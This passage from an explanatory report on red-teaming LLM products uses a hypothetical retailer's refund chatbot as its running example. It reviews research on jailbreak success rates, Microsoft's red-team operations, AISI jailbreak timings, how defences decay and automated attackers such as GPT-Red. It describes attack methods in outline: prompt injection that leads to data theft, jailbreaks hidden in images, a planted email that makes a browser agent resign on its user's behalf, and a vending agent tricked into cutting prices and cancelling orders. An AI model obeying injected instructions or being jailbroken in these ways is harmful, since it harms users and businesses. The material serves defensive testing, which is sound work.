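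A repair for one outcome also doesn't prevent the other. A filter for abusive language would miss a refund theft carried out in polite language, and a check on the refund address wouldn't stop the chatbot from writing abusive limericks. The finding most likely to apply to both is a general way to override the system prompt, such as posing as a developer running a test, but even that would probably need a separate repair for each outcome. The retailer can find any overlap with little extra work by scoring every conversation for both outcomes, regardless of which one the tester was trying to reach.

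Testing a model alone can give a very different result from testing it inside a product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test of models without the filters that surround them in production. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of the attack prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 per cent. OpenAI had generated the prompts to break earlier models, so an earlier model would be expected to score low. However, when FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards in place, it was among the hardest models to jailbreak.

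Testers can also disagree about what the forbidden outcome is. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The model scored higher in OpenAI's test without safeguards, even though OpenAI's prompts were deliberate jailbreaks. The two tests used different requests, and part of the gap probably comes from how each organisation distinguished dangerous from legitimate biology. The retailer will face the same problem with goodwill refunds, which staff sometimes grant outside the written policy.

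Red teams may need to test across several conversations, not just within one. OpenAI plans for attackers who divide a harmful task into steps that each look acceptable, then spread them over several sessions or accounts. For example, a thief could change the email address on an account on Monday and ask for a gift card on Thursday. A red team that resets the account after every conversation would miss this attack.

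Testers can find weaknesses faster when they have more access to the system. OpenAI let outside testers of GPT-5.6 read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations and see the filters' verdicts as they attacked, neither of which real attackers can see. If the retailer gives its red team the refund policy and the tool logs, the testers can see why an attack failed and spend less time guessing. But a thief without that information would need longer, so the testers' hours would be too low an estimate of the thief's.

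### Starting from the damage

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise other teams to start with the damage an attack could do and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attack techniques. The damage depends on where people use a model as well as on what it can do. The same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

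The retailer's list might start with money going to the wrong person, followed by leaks of customers' addresses and promises the shop can't keep. For the first of these, the team would look for everything that can change where a payment goes, including the refund function and the function that updates an account's email address.

Knowing what the model can do also helps a team decide what to skip. Large models can often read base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so an attacker can hide a request in it. A small model may not understand base64, in which case testing it with encoded requests would probably waste the team's time.

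In one operation, Microsoft's red team combined several weaknesses. The team used prompt injections in languages with little training data to discover which internal Python functions an application had. It then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone could not have found this attack, because the functions and the data were part of the application. A conventional code review might also have missed it, since each function could have worked as intended.

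Another operation found a serious weakness that didn't involve a model's judgement. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems outsiders can't normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A red team that saw its job as only writing prompts would have had no reason to check the video software.

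Much academic research concerns gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker calculates how small changes to the input would affect the model's output and keeps the changes that help. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well and sometimes better. One image-reading model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team asked in text, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on a picture. The retailer's assistant might have the same weakness if it accepts photos of broken vases.

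Attackers outside the laboratory seem to prefer simple methods too. In a 2022 study that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. Attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that attackers had no reason to pay for elaborate methods because most models were cheap to jailbreak. This is less true of the best-defended models in 2026, but providers guard refund policies much less heavily than questions about weapons. In *TACT-Bench*, simulated customers got past leading models by claiming urgency and inventing approvals.

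Microsoft gave Phi-3.5 its safety training only in English, yet the model's refusals and its resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages are all widely written, but the operation that stole private data began with prompts in much rarer ones. The retailer therefore shouldn't assume that a test in English and Spanish covers every language its model can read.

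The team also plays users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to receive harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract it on purpose. They tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, and asked an image generator for 50 pictures per prompt to see which gender it gave to a secretary and a boss. The retailer's equivalent is an honest customer who asks a muddled question and receives a refund that the policy forbids. An attack success rate doesn't count such mistakes because they involve no attack, but they may well cost the retailer more than fraud does.

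Some of these outcomes are hard for a red team to judge. Microsoft's team brought in specialists to assess replies on subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, where LLM judges are unreliable. The retailer already has the specialists it needs in its fraud department.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. One theoretical reason is that if a model has any chance of producing a particular output, some prompt, perhaps a very long one, will elicit it. Safety training makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. A repair can also introduce a new weakness, and a company's rules change over time. The realistic goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

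A simple model shows what this means for the retailer. Suppose a thief spends D on developing an attack and c on each attempt, and each attempt has a probability p of winning a gift card worth G. After n attempts, the expected profit is

n × (p × G − c) − D

If p is 30 per cent, G is £100, c is £5 and D is £150, each attempt earns £25 on average and the thief breaks even after six. If better defences raise the cost of developing the attack, D, to £1,500, the thief needs 60 attempts to break even. This would deter someone with one account, but not a gang with hundreds, or anyone who copies the finished method from a forum and so pays almost nothing for development.

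Reducing the success rate to 5 per cent works better in this example. Each attempt then earns £5 and costs £5, so the thief can never recover the development cost. Monitoring can also help. If the fraud department blocks the pattern after 20 attempts, the thief who spent £1,500 loses £1,000. A red team can supply most of these numbers if it records how long each attack took to develop and how easily another tester could repeat it.

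The calculation doesn't work for attackers who aren't after money. A prankster may happily spend a weekend getting a screenshot that earns nothing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that prompt injection will eventually resemble the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a major security problem in the early 2000s. Layers of defence and safer design have largely contained buffer overflows without eliminating them. David C's argument that LLMs have no firm boundary between instructions and data is a good reason to doubt that prompt injection will be contained in the same way. In the meantime, Bullwinkel and colleagues tell designers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text could output anything, including any private information it has had access to. David C recommends much the same precaution.

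### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested and has measured how much expert time it takes to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model into helping with biological misuse, and over seven hours for the later one. The two attacks worked about equally well.

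This is a large improvement, but the 40-fold difference arose partly because the testers broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public and had to invent one for the later model. Blocking known attacks could therefore account for much of the increase. The times also come from one expert team, and Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls time a pretty rough metric. The times don't show how dangerous the answers were, because AISI measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use its answers.

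Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics. For example, a provider may add a filter that checks only for dangerous biology, leaving the model's own training as the only protection on every other topic.

Effort may not explain the whole difference. AISI notes that some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against because they have few legitimate uses, so a filter can block them without turning many people away. Refunds are the opposite case because nearly everyone who asks a shop for one is honest. The retailer could invest heavily in detecting dishonest requests and still gain much less than providers have gained in biology. This is another reason for it to put more of its effort into the refund function.

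More capable models are only slightly harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Extra capability can even help an attacker, who can get a request past a filter by writing it in a language or code that the model can interpret but the filter can't.

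AISI's results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks, which providers now guard against much more heavily. In April, OpenAI reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented AISI from checking the final version.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and its fixes reduced the success rate of the best one from 10 per cent to zero. That result applied only to the jailbreak OpenAI had fixed. AISI found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. The jailbreaks it found seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI's testers had the unusual access to filters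 and screening described above, so their times aren't comparable with those from 2025.

By September, four private red-teaming companies had found no jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although OpenAI itself had found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits. Attackers have also improved. In February, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

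### The red team's instructions

A company usually gives its red team a page or two of instructions on what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some were a single sentence, and others were more than 500 words long. Some told testers to find any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. Some never explained what would count as harmful. Two exercises meant to test the same system for the same kind of harm could have almost entirely different instructions.

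The researchers then ran an experiment in which they changed only the instructions. They took the instructions from five real exercises for human testers, run by organisations such as Anthropic and Meta, and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the target was physical harm in general in the broadest version, loss of life in the next, and instructions for making the poison ricin in the most specific.

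An attacker model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and an automated method refined them against five open-weight models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the table gives the share that did.

| Kind of harm | Broad category | Narrower category | Specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
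| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More specific instructions led to fewer successes for two of the three kinds of harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent when the instructions gave the broad category to 5.3 per cent when they specified ricin. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a well-guarded harm leads to refusals, while a broad instruction lets the attacker look for requests that the model will answer.

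This makes the rates hard to compare. An attacker who may pursue any physical harm can choose an easy one, so that success isn't equivalent to getting instructions for a poison. The study also used only one specific harm of each kind. The figures for psychological harm suggest that choosing something other than ricin might have reversed the result for physical harm. Similarly, if the retailer told one team to break any rule and another to get a gift card sent to a stranger, the first team would almost certainly report more successes, but the second team's successes might matter more.

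The success rate of attacks also varied with the style of the instructions. It was 18.0 per cent with short instructions, 14.9 per cent with medium-length ones and 19.2 per cent with long ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7 per cent) than when they didn't (14.4 per cent), but less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 per cent) than when they didn't (18.7 per cent). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

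These explanations are tentative because the researchers didn't vary examples and definitions independently. They compared five original documents that either had or lacked them, but that also differed in many other ways. A retailer that deleted the definitions from its instructions hoping to find more weaknesses would be relying on little evidence. It would also make the findings harder to score, since testers and judges need to know what counts as an unauthorised refund.

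The instructions have a moderate effect overall. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the target model. Those changes would raise a 17 per cent success rate to about 20 and 21 per cent, respectively. All the factors in the model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target. Nobody has repeated the experiment with human testers, who may be better than a small attacker model at looking beyond their instructions.

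Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't rule out harms its instructions didn't cover. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentages. They also want companies to disclose the instructions along with the results, or at least describe them when the wording is too sensitive to release. The retailer should keep its instructions because rewriting them between two exercises may change the success rate even if the assistant hasn't changed.

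### Broad or narrow scope

A narrow scope lets testers study one outcome long enough to find attacks that take hours to develop. A team that spent only 20 minutes on each of 20 topics would have missed the jailbreak that took AISI seven hours. A narrow scope also makes flaws easier to fix, because engineers who know they are protecting payments, for example, can work on the payment code.

One objection to a narrow scope is that it protects only against the weaknesses the team tests for. AISI's results support this: the model that resisted biological misuse for five hours gave way on other harms in 10 minutes. The small models that Yun and colleagues trained on narrow collections of attacks showed the same pattern. A good result on one topic can also mislead buyers. Davies describes models that look very robust in the provider's own documentation, but users post toxic replies from them soon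 after release.

A company can sensibly guard against some harms more than others. A provider may spend most of its effort on preventing help with biological weapons and accept that a determined user can make its model swear. The retailer may likewise accept a crude limerick. But a company may also leave an important harm off its list, and a red team that tests only the listed harms won't discover the omission.

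Some open-ended work is therefore necessary. Microsoft's team wondered whether a persuasive model could run a telephone scam, a risk that existing safety benchmarks didn't cover. The team jailbroke a model into accepting the task, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working demonstration of an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. At the retailer, call-centre staff hear new excuses every day, so they could suggest targets that an outside security company wouldn't think of.

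When the scope is broad, testers tend to choose the attacks most likely to succeed. If a report lists 90 rude poems and one stolen gift card, readers could overlook the theft. Testers whose pay or reputation depends on the number of successes have little reason to spend a day looking for a second way to steal a gift card. They may also keep repeating one strategy, as the automated red teams in *PIPETTE* appeared to do. Ranking findings by damage helps readers notice the serious ones, but it doesn't make up for attacks that nobody tried.

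A company can avoid much of this conflict by setting each dimension of the scope separately. A thief will use whatever route gets the money. The retailer can therefore restrict an exercise to a few damaging outcomes, such as wrongful payments and leaks of customer data, while letting the testers choose the entry point, the language and the number of conversations. Microsoft's example of private data theft had one damaging outcome and a route through several parts of the application. Restricting the team to English messages in the chat window would make the exercise cheaper, but it would exclude other routes a thief could use.

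When practical limits force the retailer to exclude some routes from testing, the report should list them. A result such as "no unauthorised refunds in 300 attempts" is less reassuring if the testers never uploaded a photo, never used the account settings and started every conversation with a new account.

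## Frequency: how quickly test results go out of date

A red team's report describes an application as it was during the test. Premise 4 of the argument for red teaming is that repairs last. That premise can fail when attackers learn new methods, the provider changes the model, or the deployer changes the application built on it.

The check in the refund function will probably last longer than the retailer's other gift-card repair, the system prompt's instruction to trust only approvals in the order record. The check works until somebody edits the code or gives a thief a way around it. The instruction depends on how well the current model follows it, so a new model, a longer prompt or a more inventive thief could make it fail.

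### Three causes of decay

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) traces how attackers adapted DAN, an early family of role-play jailbreaks. OpenAI started blocking older versions as it became aware of them, and users kept rewriting the prompt. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak filter's performance changes without retraining. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a filter on the first month's data and did not update it. The filter missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later, about 27 times the initial rate.

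Most of these jailbreaks come from a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which prompts people would have tried each day, so the dates are approximate. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter. An attacker trying to beat it would probably have needed much less than nine months.

Providers now change their models faster than most companies can commission a red team. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google was still speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, arrived three weeks after its predecessor. A retailer that adopted every Flash model at the average pace of those four releases and hired a red team once a year would test roughly one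 model in ten.

The model can also change without the retailer doing anything. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched its general name for GPT-3.5 from a June 2023 version to a January 2024 version, so applications that used the general name got the new model without any change to their own code. Providers often let customers name a dated version instead, which delays the change until the provider retires that version.

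Even a fixed model version may behave differently from week to week, because the provider also maintains the software and machines that run it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests. In their own small test, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and ordinary randomness in the model's output could also have caused the failure.

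The third cause is the deployer's own changes to the application. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that changes such as revised prompts, new documents and added tools can weaken a defence that worked at launch, but it doesn't measure the effect. The retailer's developers, for example, might weaken security without realising it. One might shorten the system prompt to save money and delete the sentence about approvals. Another might let the assistant update customers' email addresses, which would give thieves a way around the refund check.

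### Old jailbreaks on new models

Few researchers have replayed the same jailbreaks on successive versions of a model, and the replays described here all concern harmful text, not refund fraud. Three of them used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but their results agree. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks from online communities on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the first two versions, but on the November version 71 per cent of these prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. That version refused them even when they asked only for the sum of one and one, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

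*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested versions from the same three months and found that handwritten jailbreaks became less effective with each update, while an automated method that wrote new prompts for each version kept a success rate above 80 per cent. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reran a set of attacks every two weeks in early 2024. When the model behind the GPT-3.5 name changed in February, handwritten jailbreaks and most of the attacks that disguise a request in code became much less effective. The success rates of the adaptive attacks PAIR and TAP stayed fairly steady.

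*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports the most informative recent replay of attacks. It covers four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. A search program evolved attacks against each model over 200 rounds, keeping the best one for every combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra then replayed each model's collection of attacks on the other three.

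Attacks evolved against the same model they were tested on succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0 on Gemma 2, 33.7 on Gemma 3 and 12.3 on Gemma 4. Attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded only 4.5 to 6.7 per cent of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.4 to 2.8 per cent on Gemma 4. A company that replayed its old attacks on Gemma 3 would have had no sign that this model was the easiest of the four to attack. Plain harmful requests would have been a better warning, because their success rate roughly doubled from 5.2 per cent on Gemma 2 to 11.3 per cent on Gemma 3.

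The replay figures make old attacks look weaker than they were, because each collection also included attacks that had failed against the original model. Only about a fifth of the Gemma 1 collection had worked on Gemma 1. Even allowing for this, at most a third of those successful attacks could also have worked on Gemma 3.

The weak points also changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83 per cent to 2 per cent, but misinformation attacks still succeeded about half the time. A test suite of mostly cybercrime prompts would have made the problem look almost solved.

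These numbers are rough. Mitra ran the search three times per model, too few to show a statistically significant difference between any two models. A larger judge checked 46 replies that the small judge had labelled harmful and confirmed 34 of them. The definition of success matters even more. The first version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that measure 44 to 46 per cent of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3.

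By contrast, *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated red team, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation, although the researchers didn't measure how often. Both findings could be right, since Mitra replayed the attacks unchanged. An old attack that fails on a new model may need only a few edits, so a red team should try editing it before marking the weakness as closed.

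A company cannot assume that a newer model is safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, but Gemma 3 appears to be an exception. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested a related kind of failure, in which agents break their constraints without a jailbreak. Across 40 scenarios, five of nine newer models did this less often than their predecessors and four did it more often. The rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

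### How long a weakness stays open

A simple model shows how the frequency and quality of testing combine. Suppose the retailer tests every T months, each test has a probability d of finding a given weakness, and a repair takes R months. A weakness that arises at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next test. It takes 1/d tests on average to find it, so after that first test there are another 1/d − 1 intervals to wait. The average time that the weakness stays open is

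T/2 + T(1/d − 1) + R = T(1/d − 1/2) + R

The table leaves out R.

| Time between tests | Chance that each test finds the weakness | Average time open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 18 months |
| 1 month | 50% | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 5% | 19.5 months |

A monthly scan that nearly always misses a weakness leaves it open for longer than a good yearly exercise does. Repair time can matter just as much. If the engineers need two months to change the refund function, a weakness in the second row stays open for 3.5 months. Weekly testing would reduce that only to about 2.3 months, so the retailer would do better to hire another engineer.

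The same model applies when the number of attempts is fixed. Suppose the retailer can make 1,200 attack attempts a year, either all at once or 100 each month. If each attempt exposes a weakness with probability p, the formula for repeated attempts gives the probability that a test of n attempts exposes it as d = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one attempt exposes the weakness | One test of 1,200 attempts | Twelve tests of 100 attempts |
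|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months open | 1.1 months open |
| 0.1% | 11.2 months open | 10.0 months open |

Spreading out the attempts greatly reduces how long an easily found weakness lasts, but makes little difference for one that is hard to find. When people do the testing, even that small benefit may disappear, because attacks that take hours to develop, like AISI's seven-hour jailbreak, don't fit into short sessions.

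The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of finding the weakness, whatever earlier tests missed. Replaying an unchanged suite breaks this assumption. Suppose the suite always catches half of the possible weaknesses and never catches the other half. Its average detection rate is 50 per cent, so with monthly tests the formula predicts that a weakness stays open for 1.5 months on average. But the weaknesses the suite catches stay open for about two weeks on average, while the rest stay open until someone, possibly an attacker, finds them another way.

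Milder differences have a similar effect. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of finding half the weaknesses and a 10 per cent chance of finding the rest, the average chance of detection is still 50 per cent, but weaknesses stay open for an average of 5.1 months. The suite's results keep improving because the retailer repairs whatever the suite catches. Each round therefore needs some attacks that the previous rounds didn't include.

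### What automated tools can repeat

Several free tools make repeated testing cheap. NVIDIA's garak sends collections of attacks to a model and automatically checks the replies. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents it to teams that have, for example, just launched an internal chatbot on an open-weight model. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building automated attacks, including conversations in which one model attacks another. Promptfoo can generate attacks from a description of an application, and developers can set it to run whenever they change the code.

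A tool of this kind can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them in the same way on the next version, as a regression suite requires. However, the ready-made attacks mostly test for faults that many applications share, such as known jailbreaks, encoded requests and leaks of the system prompt. They can't anticipate the retailer's rule that gift cards go only to addresses on file. Somebody has to write a test for that rule, create an account with suitable orders, and have the software check the payment records instead of the assistant's wording. Without this work, the retailer's assistant could pass a weekly scan for years while the invented approval kept working.

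Whether an automated attacker finds more than a person depends heavily on the attacker and the test. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 puzzles, most of which involved getting a model to reveal a secret. People solved the puzzle 69.5 per cent of the time when they used automation and 47.6 per cent of the time when they worked manually. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight.

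In one automated session, 613 attempts to read a forbidden database table failed, and the 614th worked because it misspelt the table's name. Few people would have made that many attempts. In another puzzle, a person got the secret in only 12 attempts by phrasing the request as a riddle. Manual solutions were generally quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

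The comparison between automated and manual attacks is unfair. People who can write an attack program may be better at solving the puzzles anyway, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people don't automate a puzzle they can solve in five minutes. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. The researchers' company, Dreadnode, runs the puzzle site and has an interest in automated red teaming.

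*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares human and automated attacks more directly, using 29 indirect prompt injection scenarios in which a defence protected the agent. For each scenario, at least one person in a public competition broke the defence. An automated search that used up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 69 per cent of them. However, the human result pools the attempts of many people, often hundreds, while the automated result comes from a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search.

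OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the opposite result for a specially trained attacker model. In a copy of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, so the retailer shouldn't expect similar results from a free scanner.

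People and programs also miss different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often fail to find inputs that look unnatural but work very well. A program can find these by trying enough variations. A person from the fraud department is more likely to ask what happens when the customer changes their email address first. The retailer can have people look for new strategies and have a program try hundreds of variations of each one, then add the successful variations to the regression suite.

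### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

Atlas is a browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. Its agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so anybody who can put text on a page or in an email can try an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuous cycle of attack and repair:

1. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent.
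2. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator works out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before it submits a final version.
3. When a new kind of attack succeeds, OpenAI trains an updated agent on attacks that currently beat it. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards.
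4. OpenAI releases the updated agent to users, and the search continues. The company can also add techniques that it sees in real attacks.

In one example, the attacker planted an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

A loop like this can reduce every part of the exposure formula. T is short because the search runs continuously, and R can be short because OpenAI controls both the model and the browser. The attacker keeps learning, so its chance of finding something new needn't fall the way a fixed test suite's does. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see.

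OpenAI reported that the attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither its human red teaming nor outside reports, and that it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It did not report the attack success rate before or after the update, how many days passed between finding the attacks and releasing the fix, or whether the new agent refused more legitimate tasks. The account is good evidence that the loop produced a fix, but it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

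Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer limits on what browser agents may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. Such limits would complement a faster red-teaming loop, because the loop shortens the time each weakness stays exploitable and the limits reduce what an attacker can do in the meantime.

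In July 2026, OpenAI published some of the missing figures, though for its general models, not Atlas. Over six months it had trained a series of stronger attackers, the latest being GPT-Red, and used them in training each production model since GPT-5.3. One kind of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

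GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so although the test scenarios were new, this figure mainly measures resistance to a familiar attacker.

Applications built on a better model can still be unsafe. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The system's minimum price of $0.50 held, but it was too low to save the owner much.

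### Testing by calendar and testing after a change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and earlier failures. Software reruns the set whenever the company changes the model, the prompt templates, the way the application searches for documents, or much of the document collection. The comparison checks for broken rules, such as a weaker refusal, and doesn't require the new replies to match the old ones word for word. Chishti and colleagues add a rule that if any category of test falls below a threshold set by the deployer, the company holds back the update until someone has reviewed it.

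Testing a change before release removes the wait for the next scheduled test. If every weakness arrived with a change, and the retailer made a change every T months, the average time a weakness stayed open would fall from T(1/d − 1/2) to T(1/d − 1), excluding repair time. With monthly changes, it would fall from 0.6 months to 0.1 if the chance of detection were 90 per cent, and from 19.5 months to 19 if it were 5 per cent. Pre-release testing is therefore most useful for catching the return of weaknesses that the company already knows how to test for, such as the one caused when the developer deleted the sentence about approvals.

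Testing only after changes doesn't account for attackers learning new methods. If the retailer doesn't change its assistant for a year, nothing triggers a test, even if thieves spend that year sharing methods on a forum. This approach also misses changes the provider doesn't announce. Tests on fixed dates cover both cases, within the limits of what they can detect.

The filter that Piet and colleagues studied gives some evidence on how often such a schedule needs to run. Retraining the filter every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, raised the share of jailbreaks it caught from 95.8 to 99.7 per cent, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. In the last month of the data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly. Frequency mattered more when the researchers started with only one week of human-labelled examples instead of a month. At three false alarms per thousand,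 the filter caught 97.3 per cent of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6 per cent when retrained monthly, which was about the same as without retraining.

Frequent retraining helped little against unfamiliar kinds of attack. The filter caught only 10 and 14 per cent of the successful attacks from two automated methods missing from its training data. A second system takes a prompt that drew a harmful reply, swaps in ten other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51 and 79 per cent of the same attacks. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add the new attack to the filter's training data. At the retailer, an unusual refund in the logs could likewise trigger a test within days.

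The retailer could combine the two approaches as follows.

| What has changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The wording of the system prompt | The regression suite and the honest requests that resemble its attacks |
| The model version | The same, plus new attacks developed against the new model |
| A tool or a permission | Everything the assistant can now do, including combinations with older tools |
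| Help pages or other documents | Instructions planted in the text, and who can open which records |
| Attackers' methods, after someone publishes a new jailbreak | The same strategy, aimed at refunds and customer data |
| Nothing that the retailer knows of | A short suite every week, and a search for new attacks every few months |

Of the rows in the table, changes in model version are the most expensive to handle. Mitra's results suggest that an old test suite can miss most of a new model's flaws, so a company that adopts every release must either pay for a new search each time or accept the risk of missing them. It could instead stay on a dated version for six months and test each replacement properly, but it would then wait longer for the provider's safety improvements.

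The retailer also has to decide which failures should block a release. If a repaired attack still works 1 per cent of the time and the suite tries it 300 times, at least one attempt will succeed in 95 per cent of runs. If any success blocked a release, nearly every release would be blocked, and developers would soon learn to ignore the rule. For rude replies, the retailer should compare the success rate with the previous version's and allow for chance. But the refund function should reject every request to send a gift card to an unknown address, so even one success in 300 means the code is broken and the release should wait.

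## Independence: who does the testing

If the developers who built the retailer's refund function also write its tests, one mistaken belief can leave a gap in both. Suppose they think customers can change an email address only on the account page, when the assistant can change it too. They won't guard or test that route. Someone who has never seen the code might try it in the first hour of testing.

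### Four kinds of independence

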